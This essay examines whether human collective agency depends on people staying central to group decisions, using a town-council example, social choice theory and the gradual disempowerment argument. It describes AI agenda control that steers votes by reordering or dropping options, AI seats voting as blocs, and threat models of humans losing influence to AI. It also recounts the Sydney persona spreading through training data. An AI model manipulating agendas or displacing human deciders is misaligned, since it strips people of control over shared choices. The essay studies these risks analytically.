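# Does Human Agency Depend on People Staying at the Centre of Group Decisions?

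## What it means for people to decide as a group

Collective agency is the capacity of people acting together to set shared aims, choose between options and revise their choices. Committees, firms, courts, electorates and states exercise it when they decide something for all their members. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to take part in such decisions, and researchers disagree about how much of the work people could hand over and still govern themselves. Some think human agency depends on people staying at the centre of group decisions. Others think people could give up much of that central role and keep what matters, or that the loss would be worth accepting.

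### One decision, stage by stage

When a town council with money for one new clinic chooses where to build it, the decision starts well before the vote. Residents complain about the journey to the nearest doctor, and a councillor raises the matter. Officials narrow the available plots to a few workable ones, advisers estimate costs and patient numbers, and the councillors debate and vote. Contractors then build the clinic, and a year or two later somebody checks whether the people who needed it are using it.

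An AI system can enter at any of these stages. While residents are still raising the issue, a system may sort their messages by urgency, which affects the complaints a councillor reads. Residents can also use AI to write the messages, as can a landowner who wants to sell a plot. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* describes the extreme case, in which a public agency receives a million coherent submissions, all within the rules, and cannot process them. A town hall has less capacity, so far fewer submissions would overwhelm it.

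Suppose that, at the drafting stage, officials ask a system to cut twelve plots down to three. The councillors keep all their votes, but nine plots never come before them. This is agenda control, the power to determine which options reach the deciders, or in what order, without casting a vote. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, calls it the subtlest of three ways AI could erode human agency. He explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people would not even know about the options the AI had excluded.

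Advising is a more familiar role for AI. A system could forecast patient numbers for each plot, or act as an AI mediator, which drafts statements that the councillors might all accept but has no vote. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) counts clinical decision-support systems built from several AI agents among the ways AI has already entered collective decisions.

The other two mechanisms in the RAND interview concern the vote itself. In disenfranchisement, automation removes people from the decision, as would happen if the council let a scoring program pick the plot. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems in effect become members of the deciding group. A mild case would be an absent councillor's seat being filled by an AI proxy, a system that argues or votes on behalf of a particular person.

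Once the council has voted, somebody has to turn "a clinic on Mill Lane by spring" into contracts, staffing and opening hours. For now, people specify most of the end goals of AI systems, as *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) observes, and the systems are free to choose sub-goals and plans. Those choices can matter a good deal. A scheduling system that closes the clinic at five may do more to determine who gets treated than the choice of plot did. Review has a similar weakness, because if the system that recommended the plot also selects the measures of success, the council could have no way of noticing a mistake.

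In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, the economist Anton Korinek (2026) describes a path for AI from tool to adviser to agent to autonomous actor. In the clinic case, a system could go through all four stages in drafting and carrying out decisions while the councillors continued to vote on them.

### Agency, alone and together

In the broadest philosophical sense, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. On the standard conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, this means acting intentionally, and usually for a reason. Some philosophers think distinctively human agency requires more. Harry Frankfurt held that persons, unlike other agents, care about which of their desires move them. Michael Bratman looks for policies by which a person takes a stand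 on her own motives, a stand she can later re-examine and revise.

Chai and Railton prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing the surroundings, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviour, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all of this without outside control. On their account, even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency. People fear losing more than this bare capacity to act. Their fear is closer to losing agency in Bratman's sense, the ability to take a stand on where things are going and to change that stand later. The definition of collective agency extends that ability to groups, so it includes setting aims and revising choices as well as making them.

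The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguishes three forms of agency. People act individually on what they can control directly, by proxy when they influence others who have the means to act for them, and collectively when they pool knowledge and resources to shape their future. A resident of the town does all three when she picks her doctor, lobbies her councillor and joins a campaign for the clinic.

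A group that can no longer make joint decisions has lost collective agency, even if its members have more individual choice than before. Imagine that an AI system takes over deciding where every public building in the town goes. Residents still choose their jobs, homes, friends and doctors, and with AI help they may have more options for each. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations that he once thought beyond him. But such gains don't give residents a say in where the clinic goes, and there is only one clinic for everybody. A resident can drive further or move house, and if enough people move, the town will change, though nobody will have chosen the change. Residents make their private choices within arrangements that only a joint decision can alter.

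It is less clear whether a group must use its capacity to decide together in order to keep it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) defines collective self-governance as both a capacity and an ongoing act of deciding together how to run a community. By that definition, a town that has stopped deciding has already lost part of its self-governance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is less demanding. It holds that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action, provided that they can in practice shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A town that delegates its siting decisions but could take them back next year meets this standard. Much of the disagreement about AI and group decisions is about how long people who have stopped deciding would remain able to take decisions back.

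### Groups as agents

A newspaper report that a council has decided something may be shorthand for what the councillors did, or it may describe something the council itself did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the second reading in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They count anything as an agent if it represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on the two together. A well-organised council, firm or state can meet all three conditions.

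List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that the social sciences cannot explain the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents with goals, and that if an explanation requires a property, there is provisional reason to believe the property is real. The argument does not apply to every group of people. Pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, and in List's view neither do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

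The more surprising part of the book is about how a group's view relates to its members' views. Suppose three councillors agree to build on Mill Lane if, and only if, enough patients live nearby and the town can afford the plot.

| | Enough patients nearby? | Affordable? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
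| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each councillor is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit prove that this problem arises generally for logically connected questions like these. No procedure can meet four requirements at once: accept any combination of consistent and complete individual judgements (universal domain), always return a consistent and complete group judgement (collective rationality), count all members equally (anonymity), and settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' views on that proposition (systematicity). Any three of the four are compatible. List and Pettit would relax systematicity and let some propositions take priority. For example, if the council votes on the two conditions and derives the answer from them, it builds on Mill Lane, although two of its three members think it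 should not.

List and Pettit argue that this gap gives a group some autonomy from its members. In *Group Agency*, his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Raimo Tuomela notes the obvious reply that the members, or at least some individuals, still decide which procedure the group uses. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, go further and reject the theorem's axioms, arguing that they neither describe how groups judge nor state norms that group judgements ought to meet. If they are right, the theorem lends less support to the claim that groups can be agents with minds of their own. The table does not depend on the axioms, since it involves only counting.

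Tuomela's reply holds, however, only while people choose the procedure. If an AI system drafts the motion, it determines whether Mill Lane gets a clinic by asking councillors one question or two, even if none of them changes her mind. Agenda control can therefore work through the form of a question as well as the list of options.

List's extension to AI starts from the idea that the same kind of agency can run on different hardware, which is biological in animals and people, electronic in robots, and social in a council. On his account, a group agent is therefore a special case of artificial intelligence. But he notes that a group agent is made up of people and cannot act unless some of them do, whereas people only create an AI system, which may need little or nothing from them once it is running.

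If agency depends on how a group is organised and not on what its parts are made of, a council could replace its members with AI systems one at a time and still meet all three conditions. The council would still be an agent and would still decide where clinics go, but the townspeople would have lost their collective agency. That a group still functions as an agent is therefore poor evidence that people still run it. Conversely, strikers can exercise collective agency by setting and revising aims together without forming a group agent in List's sense.

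Other writers resist the parallel at an earlier step. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) grants that collections of AI agents divide up work and produce joint results much as organisations do, but denies that a committee of such agents creates legitimacy by deliberating. A decision procedure has legitimacy when it gives those who lose a reason to accept the result. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) starts from a "volitional" view of agency, on which the metaphor of AI as a person fails altogether. It recommends treating AI as the outcome of political processes, which means asking which people put an AI councillor in its position.

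### Five roles and what "centre" could mean

People can relate to a group decision in at least five ways. In an ordinary town, voters and councillors together cover all five, so people seldom need to tell them apart, but delegating decisions to AI can separate them.

| Role | In the clinic decision | What being at the centre would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | Councillors vote, and their votes settle the site | No site wins unless enough people choose it |
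| Holder of a veto | A system picks the site and the council can refuse it | Nothing goes ahead over people's objection |
| Setter of aims | The council asks for short journeys for residents without cars, and a system finds the site | People fix the standard by which options win or lose |
| Source of information about preferences | A system works out from surveys and complaints what residents want | The choice responds to what people want |
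| Beneficiary | Residents use the clinic | The choice serves people's interests |

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) focus on who decides. They track how many people remain in decisive coalitions, the sets of members whose shared preference settles a choice whatever the others want. A veto gives people less power than it appears to from outside. If a system proposes plots of land for a town's clinic, the council can reject each one, but it cannot obtain a plot that the system never proposes, and each rejection delays the clinic.

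Two existing methods of training AI models show the difference between setting aims and supplying information about preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's stated preferences between its outputs. In constitutional AI, people supply a list of high-level principles. Conitzer et al., in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, point out that people's input may diverge under either method, and ask how to combine it. The same problem would remain if people set only the aims. A town that wants short journeys, low costs and a site near the school has to decide which matters most, and that is itself a group decision, with its own drafting stage and openings for agenda control.

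List uses a shorter set of roles to decide who answers for what an organisation or an AI system does. People can be responsible if they knowingly enacted the decision, authorised it, or designed the organisation or system that produced it. Deciders, veto-holders and people who set aims all fit at least one of these roles, but someone who only filled in a survey or attends the clinic does not. This suggests a rough line between people who take part in a decision and people who are only consulted about it or affected by it. Few people would call a well-treated patient a participant in the siting decision, while a group of deciders has collective agency almost by definition, at least if it also controls its aims and can revise its choices. The hard cases are groups that only hold a veto or set aims, because they meet part of the definition and rely on AI systems for the rest.

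### Three claims and four views

The worry that AI will cost people their collective agency contains three separate claims:

1. AI systems will displace people from group decisions.
2. That displacement would end human agency.
3. The end of human agency would be bad.

A person can accept any of these claims and doubt the others. The claim that displacement will happen is a forecast. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* argues that ceding decisions to AI would result from collective human decisions and is not inevitable, so the forecast is partly about human choices.

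Whether displacement would end human agency depends partly on what "agency" means and partly on whether people could reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes two quantities. *H*, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much effective influence people have at a given time. *Q* is the conditional probability that people avoid permanently losing meaningful agency. Both are conceptual shorthand, and nobody has measured either, but one can be high while the other is low. A town under emergency administration for a year has a low *H* and perhaps a high *Q*. A town whose councillors still vote, but whose last competent planner has just retired, might have a high *H* and a low *Q*.

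The view that losing agency would be bad is a value judgement, and people hold it for different reasons. Boudreaux's reason, in the RAND interview, is that agency is what allows people to set and pursue everything else they value. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes might answer that a town's residents make a fair trade if they get better clinics but have no say in them.

Four views differ on these claims and on which human role is worth keeping. The first is that people keep control only while institutions need them, so many small replacements by AI could end human influence without a takeover. This process is called gradual disempowerment. The second is that deciding together is valuable in itself, whatever the quality of the result. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* puts it as "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". The third is that AI systems should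 take over major decisions. This would mean accepting a decision-handoff, the point at which AI systems make the important choices in practice, whoever holds formal authority. The fourth is that people should set the aims and let AI systems do the rest.

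## The view that people keep control only while institutions need them

A council that wants to open a clinic needs residents to pay local taxes, and planners, builders and nurses to do the work. Any of these people can refuse, leave or do the job badly, so a council that ignored them for long enough would struggle to get anything built. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence on people has probably done more than voting to keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with what people want. They fear that AI will end it by replacing people in a long series of sensible steps, without anybody planning the result.

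### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to governments and markets as well as to AI. They do not claim that present arrangements are just. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People take part in large social systems, such as governments and markets, which mostly produce outcomes that people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
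2. Two things keep these systems aligned: deliberate human action, such as voting and buying, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems relied less on people, both would weaken, and outcomes might drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
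6. If many of them drifted together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet basic needs.

The argument depends on the second claim. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately try to steer a system, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a firm, or turning down jobs in an industry they dislike. Implicit control doesn't require that intention. A woman who buys coffee on her way to work isn't trying to steer anything, yet farmers, hauliers and baristas have organised their working lives around customers like her because she has money to spend, which she earns by working. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures for the United States in which consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Those shares measure people's part in the economy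 rather than how far they direct it, but they give an idea of how much would change if wages disappeared.

Much explicit control depends on implicit control. A strike works only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers have money to withhold. AI that does the work more cheaply would therefore weaken both kinds of control. According to Kulveit and colleagues, earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic. People could move into work that called for more judgement, but AI could compete for that work too.

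The argument does not require an AI system to disobey anyone. If a firm already profits from keeping people hooked on an app, a system that faithfully follows the firm's instructions will be better at keeping them hooked. Most accounts of AI catastrophe, by contrast, begin with a system that escapes or deceives its makers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but assign no probabilities to the six claims, several of which contain a "might" or a "may".

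### What a state needs from its people

The state is the hardest case for this argument, and so the best test of it, because votes seem to give people control even when they have no job. Kulveit and colleagues name three things that governments now get from people and could later get from AI: tax revenue, armed force, and the work of making and applying the law.

On taxes, they follow the historian Charles Tilly, who held that states became more inclusive largely because they relied on their subjects for money, labour and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on its residents' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Kulveit and colleagues say this helped turn even autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, about two generations after they began investing in schooling and the rule of law. If a data centre on the edge of the clinic town came to pay nine-tenths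 of the council's revenue, the council would lose very little money if residents moved away in protest, but a great deal if the data centre lost power.

The closest real example is the rentier state, whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues report that people who pay no tax tend to engage less in politics, and that such governments can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts their conclusion but doubts that taxes matter so much. He recalls Mitt Romney's remark about the "47%" of Americans who paid no income tax, presumably because those people kept their votes. Norway also fits the argument poorly, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may do more to prevent accountable government than to undo it, and most countries now adopting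 AI would, like Norway, already have accountable governments.

Governments also need people for armed force, whether or not they need their taxes. A government cannot antagonise its soldiers and police, or the families they come from, too much, because they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would loosen this constraint, and a government that could predict unrest could stop a protest before it began. Mowshowitz regards the ability to rebel as a key check that the six claims leave out. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolution as a last resort in their chapter on the state, so they and Mowshowitz differ mainly in emphasis.

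Officials provide a less visible check on government. Somebody has to apply even a rigidly worded law, and a clerk can use her discretion or ask her manager an awkward question. AI officials, if their operators can control them, would not take bribes, build up a following or object on grounds of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues list these traits among the reasons why governments will want AI officials, along with lower costs and competition from other states. Citizens would gain more honest administration but lose the protection they get from officials who object.

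In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, elections continue, crime falls and public services improve. Politicians still pass laws but rely on AI for advice on what to pass, how to word it and what existing law means. Under absolute disempowerment, the state serves its own survival, its rules become too complex for people to follow without AI help, and officials come to see human involvement as a source of delay or a security risk.

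An institution can need people without serving them. Slave economies, for example, depended heavily on the labour of people who had no say. Need gives people leverage only if they can withhold what the institution needs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have seized property and committed genocide while still relying on human beings. They reply that this reliance left people some influence, and that systems which failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed, but this is much weaker protection than control.

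Pensioners are a possible counterexample. They do little paid work and provide no soldiers, yet many governments treat them well. They vote, and workers expect to become pensioners themselves. This suggests that institutions can serve people they do not need, at least while those people live among others who are needed. Votes alone might not protect a whole population that had become economically useless. Kulveit and colleagues think the government would then risk less by withdrawing rights, because angering such people would do it little harm.

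Nobody has observed a modern state that could do without its population. Kulveit and colleagues use this to explain why people overlook implicit control, since they have never seen a state without it. It also means that nobody can test the claim directly. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asked for more concrete scenarios and more empirical support, and mentioned rentier states as one of the few places where the essay offers any. That criticism seems fair. The evidence supports the view that dependence on people has often restrained governments, but it doesn't show how much restraint would remain without that dependence.

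### How losses could feed one another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state could rescue the economy, or that culture could restrain the state, because each might stop needing people.

A firm that insisted on close human oversight would compete with firms that did not. AI workers can be copied for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow minimum-wage laws for people but have few equivalent costs for AI. If people expect AI to replace workers, that may happen sooner, because students have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, and firms have less reason to train them. Firms would then have fewer skilled people to hire and more reason to use AI.

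Kulveit and colleagues apply an idea from evolutionary theory to culture. Customs, stories and ideologies have always needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. This limit weakens once AI systems can also create and pass on ideas. Their example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company, Llama 3.1 405B. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small. People also did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney entertaining. The case therefore shows that machines can help preserve a cultural pattern, but it is far from an example of culture without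 people.

These changes can reinforce one another. A firm that replaces its staff saves on wages, and can spend some of the savings on lobbying for rules that make further replacement easier and on advertising that makes replacement seem normal. Wages then fall further, and people have less money to lobby back. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence policy and public attitudes, even while it still needed people to buy cigarettes.

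The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic leverage over people, who would depend on it for income when they had once funded it. They find similar trade-offs in other remedies. Rules to protect people from AI-driven culture would give the state more power over what its citizens read and hear, while stronger direct democracy would leave the state more exposed to any changes in that culture.

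In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a post giving his own views, Kulveit complains that people respond to the argument by moving the problem from one system to another. When he raises the loss of wages, they say the state will redistribute. When he says the state may stop caring, they appeal to democratic values, and when he questions whether those values will last, they suggest an economic or political fix. He grants that each answer is reasonable by itself, but objects that all the systems would be losing their need for people at the same time, so each fix puts more strain on the system it relies on to keep people in power.

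This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that some other institution will always cope, but it doesn't show that none will. Kulveit and colleagues describe the influence of one system on another as neutral with respect to human values. If so, a well-functioning state can repair an economy, just as a badly functioning economy can corrupt a state. To predict that things will get worse, they also need the premise that firms, governments and individuals will all have reasons to replace people. Competition makes this plausible for firms. It is less obvious for a court, or for a town council, which doesn't lose its town to a rival if it keeps its human planners. Such bodies have some freedom to keep people, though a national government that feared a rival power might take it away.

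Even a combined loss need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence on AI would not be enough. The sixth claim therefore depends on whether people could recover the skills and powers they had given up.

### Measuring who decides

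Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting the process early by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. Moon and Boudreaux offer a more direct measure of collective agency. They count coalitions using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision.

A coalition is decisive if its members settle the group's choice whenever they agree. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced this idea, as Eastaugh (2024) recounts in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

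In Moon and Boudreaux's model, AI erodes agency through disenfranchisement, AI enfranchisement and agenda control, the same pathways as in Boudreaux's interview. They identify a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

Arrow's theorem shows how close an ordinary group can be to that state. Suppose a finite group ranks at least three options using a procedure that turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. Suppose also that the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does (unanimity), and that its ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two (independence). Arrow proved that one member must then be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

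Eastaugh sets out a result by Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann, which implies that under Arrow's conditions the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is itself decisive, and that if the group splits into two parts, one of them is decisive. Taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a smallest decisive coalition that lies inside all the others. If it contained both Ann and Bob, we could split the group into Ann on one side and everyone else on the other. One side would have to be decisive and therefore contain the smallest coalition, but neither side contains both Ann and Bob. So the smallest coalition has only one member, who is the dictator.

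A group that met all of Arrow's conditions would thus already be in the terminal state, without any AI. Majority rule avoids this. In a council of five, members A, B and C can settle any question if they agree, and so can C, D and E, but the only member in both groups is C, who can settle nothing alone. However, majority rule may not rank the options consistently, and whoever controls the agenda can then influence the outcome.

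### A council of five

In an example that is not from Moon and Boudreaux, five councillors decide by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. AI systems then begin to take over seats.

| AI seats | Three humans | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AI | Three AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
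| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

While AI holds two of the five seats, the three people can still decide any question without AI support, but only if all three agree. Once AI takes a third seat, the two remaining people can no longer do this, and the three AI seats can decide any question by agreeing among themselves. The number of minimal coalitions of three stays at ten throughout, so the change appears only in a measure of who belongs to them.

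If the council instead disenfranchised two people by abolishing their seats, any two of the remaining three councillors could decide. The number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to three and their size from three to two, while every member would still be human.

Counting seats can also understate the power of AI systems that vote together. The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter is decisive in a different sense. It counts the combinations of the other votes in which this voter's choice changes the result, called swings. Five independent councillors each have a swing in 6 of 16 combinations, so each has 20% of the voting power. If two AI seats always vote as one bloc, the bloc changes the result in six of the eight combinations of the three human votes, those in which one or two people vote yes. Each human councillor changes it in only two of eight combinations, when the other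 two people both disagree with the bloc. The bloc therefore has six of the twelve swings, or 50% of the voting power, with 40% of the seats, while each person has about 17% of the power.

If the AI systems held three seats and voted as a bloc, no human vote would ever change a result. In practice, this is Moon and Boudreaux's terminal state. Whether AI seats would vote together depends on how people set them up. Two copies of one model that read the same documents might well agree, but two AI proxies for councillors with opposite views should often disagree. The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true of a real council.

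Agenda control needs no seats at all. Suppose that all five councillors are human and rank three possible sites for the clinic like this:

| Councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Mill Lane | Station Road | Park Street |
| Two | Station Road | Park Street | Mill Lane |
| One | Park Street | Mill Lane | Station Road |

In straight votes between two sites, Mill Lane beats Station Road by three to two, Station Road beats Park Street by four to one, and Park Street beats Mill Lane by three to two. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle. If the council votes on two sites first and then puts the winner against the third, the site held back for the last vote always wins. An AI system that schedules the votes can therefore make any of the three sites win. It can also do this by leaving one site off the list, since a single vote then decides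 between the other two.

This leaves all ten human coalitions intact and all three metrics unchanged. Moon and Boudreaux treat agenda control as a separate pathway and call for benchmarks that would show when AI systems shape the options people see. The example suggests that such benchmarks are essential, because a council could score perfectly on coalitions and still have very little control over where the clinic goes. The trick has limits. If one site would beat each of the others in a straight vote, no voting order can defeat it as long as councillors vote for the site they prefer, though a system could still drop it from the list. Councillors who noticed the cycle could also insist on choosing the order themselves.

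### A ruling coalition of people

The definition of the terminal state does not mention AI. Three councillors from one party who always vote together dominate a council of five as completely as three AI seats would, and an absolute monarch fits the definition better than either. The definition as worded also fits a committee that acts only by unanimous agreement. The whole committee is its only decisive coalition, so a single minimal coalition decides everything, even though any member can block any decision. A tyranny also has a single minimal coalition, but it differs from the committee in that coalition's size and membership.

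Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that in the end state "the AIs are in control". This claim goes beyond the mathematics, so it needs a separate reason, and Kulveit and colleagues give part of one. A human ruling clique has always needed soldiers and officials, most of them outside the clique, who could desert. If AI did their work, the clique would be secure against everyone else, and most people would lose their say. AI would take control from the clique only if competition then pushed the clique to delegate its own decisions as well.

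For this reason some critics worry more about a clique seizing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates the risks in the paper as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The figure is a guess, but the ordering is reasonable if one expects somebody to seize power before a slow process finishes. Kulveit accepts in his own post that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first, and adds that it makes coups more likely. On that view the slow process helps cause the fast one, so the two estimates are harder to separate than a ten-to-one ratio implies.

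Others doubt that the argument about the clique extends to AI. By Mowshowitz's account, the economist Tyler Cowen assumes that people will control AI systems because they own them, and that any threat would have to come from AI systems coordinating with one another. Mowshowitz answers that the argument doesn't depend on AI systems rebelling or coordinating. He thinks it does require a seventh assumption, that people will set AI systems up to act on their own because those who keep giving instructions will lose to those who don't. Ownership may also protect people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats kept their land while the main source of wealth moved elsewhere. Their example suggests that owners of ordinary property could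 lose power too, but it applies less to people who own AI systems, since they would own the new source of wealth.

### Did people ever have a centre of control?

Markets and bureaucracies settle many matters without anyone choosing the result, such as how many people in a country become nurses or what a loaf of bread costs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) attributes to a 2021 work by Lee the objection that people cannot lose control they never had. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite work that lends some support to this objection. One of their sources argues that competition between states forces them to do whatever is effective, whether or not it is good for people. Another argues that company law can oblige a corporation to harm human welfare if the harm profits its shareholders. Mowshowitz thinks that ordinary people already have little effective influence,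 and that society gets by because it is rich enough to survive being badly run.

The objection that nobody was ever in charge succeeds against anyone who thinks humanity as a whole has been in control. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because the coffee drinker in their example was never at the centre of any group decision. She had influence because producers wanted her money and an employer wanted her work, and she can lose that influence whether or not anyone was ever in charge.

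Chin and colleagues define control more exactly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A town can control where its clinic goes, even though nobody controls the national economy on which its budget depends. They also count a group's inability to come together and choose goals as a lack of control. By this standard, humanity as a whole has seldom had much control, though families, firms, towns and states have had more. It is therefore misleading to say that "humanity is losing control", but many groups could still lose the control they now have. AI could cause this through disruption alone, without gaining control itself. Chin and colleagues think that such losses have been possible for a long time, with systems far below human ability.

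The objection still has some force, because implicit influence is not collective agency. Coffee drinkers don't set a shared aim or revise a joint choice. They get what they want because others profit from providing it, so they are beneficiaries and a source of information about preferences. A council deciding on a clinic does exercise collective agency, and the argument applies to it indirectly. The council can carry out its decisions because taxpayers, planners and builders cooperate, and residents can make it listen because it needs them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people can be far from the centre of most decisions and still have collective agency, provided that the institutions around them cannot manage without them.

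### Institutions that no longer need the people they serve

AI might also protect people whom institutions no longer need. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the paper treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself, when people are often selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could do better on every count. Such AI might even increase people's effective control over their situation. A more modest version of this argument, which doesn't require a wholesale handover, addresses Kulveit's worry about the state. If citizens are protected because soldiers and clerks can refuse orders, AI soldiers and clerks could refuse them too. A system that would not fire on peaceful protesters or quietly strike voters off the register would preserve that check without a person in every post, and it might refuse more reliably than a frightened young conscript.

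Kulveit's reply concerns the principal, the person or group whose aims an agent is meant to serve. He thinks people who place their hopes in aligned AI often picture an assistant loyal to them personally. He expects that powerful AI will more likely come from a large company or a government, whose leaders will decide what it is aligned to. By then, weaker AI systems will have operated inside those institutions for years, changing their incentives and reducing their need for people. A government that buys AI soldiers may well prefer obedient ones. Kulveit doesn't rule out that better thinking by AI could solve the problem, but he argues that an AI system loyal to an institution that has stopped caring about people would not be on people's side.

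The same reply applies to a commenter's suggestion, in the LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that corrigible AI would deal with the problem. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. This is valuable, but it matters who has that power, and in the case that worries Kulveit, a ministry or a board of directors has it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with the problems as they appear. But relative disempowerment looks like success, with growth up, crime down and services improving, so people might have little reason to object until objecting no longer worked. Mowshowitz adds that stopping the use of AI across an economy would take more coordination than pausing its development, which governments have already found hard to agree on. However, the losses would not happen everywhere at once. People who saw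 a neighbouring country stop holding meaningful elections could respond, as long as their own government still needed them. Whether they would respond in time depends largely on how quickly AI replaces people and whether anyone is watching for the right signs.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want to use social choice theory to give people collective control of AI, whereas Moon and Boudreaux use it to measure how people lose power over joint decisions. Bachmann and colleagues observe that existing work on democratic control has mostly dealt with large-scale governance. On their approach, an AI system's principal could be a group, and the system would combine the members' input by a known rule. The companies and governments that build AI would have to accept such a rule, and they have most reason to accept it now, while they still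 need customers, taxpayers and staff.

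## The view that deciding together is valuable in itself

Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives people no reason to object to AI systems that keep serving them after institutions no longer need people. Suppose a town handed its building decisions to such a system, which never favoured anyone or changed for the worse, and the clinics were better than any the council would have chosen. Some people would still object because they think taking part in decisions about a shared life is valuable in itself, much as a friendship is worth more than the favours friends do each other. They have several reasons for this view, some of which are compatible with far more delegation than others.

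### Authors of their own rules

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that obeying a law one has prescribed for oneself is freedom. On this view, the residents of a community govern themselves only if they make their own rules, even if the rules they would receive from elsewhere are good.

Correctly predicting a choice is not the same as making it, even when the result is identical. Suppose a system predicted without error how the town would vote after a full debate, then carried out that decision. The town would get exactly the clinics it would have voted for, and its councillors would save time. If only results mattered, nobody could complain. But the townspeople would not have chosen the clinics, just as a woman would not have chosen to marry if a registrar correctly predicted whom she would marry and posted her the certificate.

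The lack of debate also matters. A resident who wants the clinic on her own street might give way after hearing from a neighbour who cannot drive. The predicting system skips that conversation and acts on the opinion she would have reached, while she still holds her old one. She may well resent a decision that she would have supported if they had talked.

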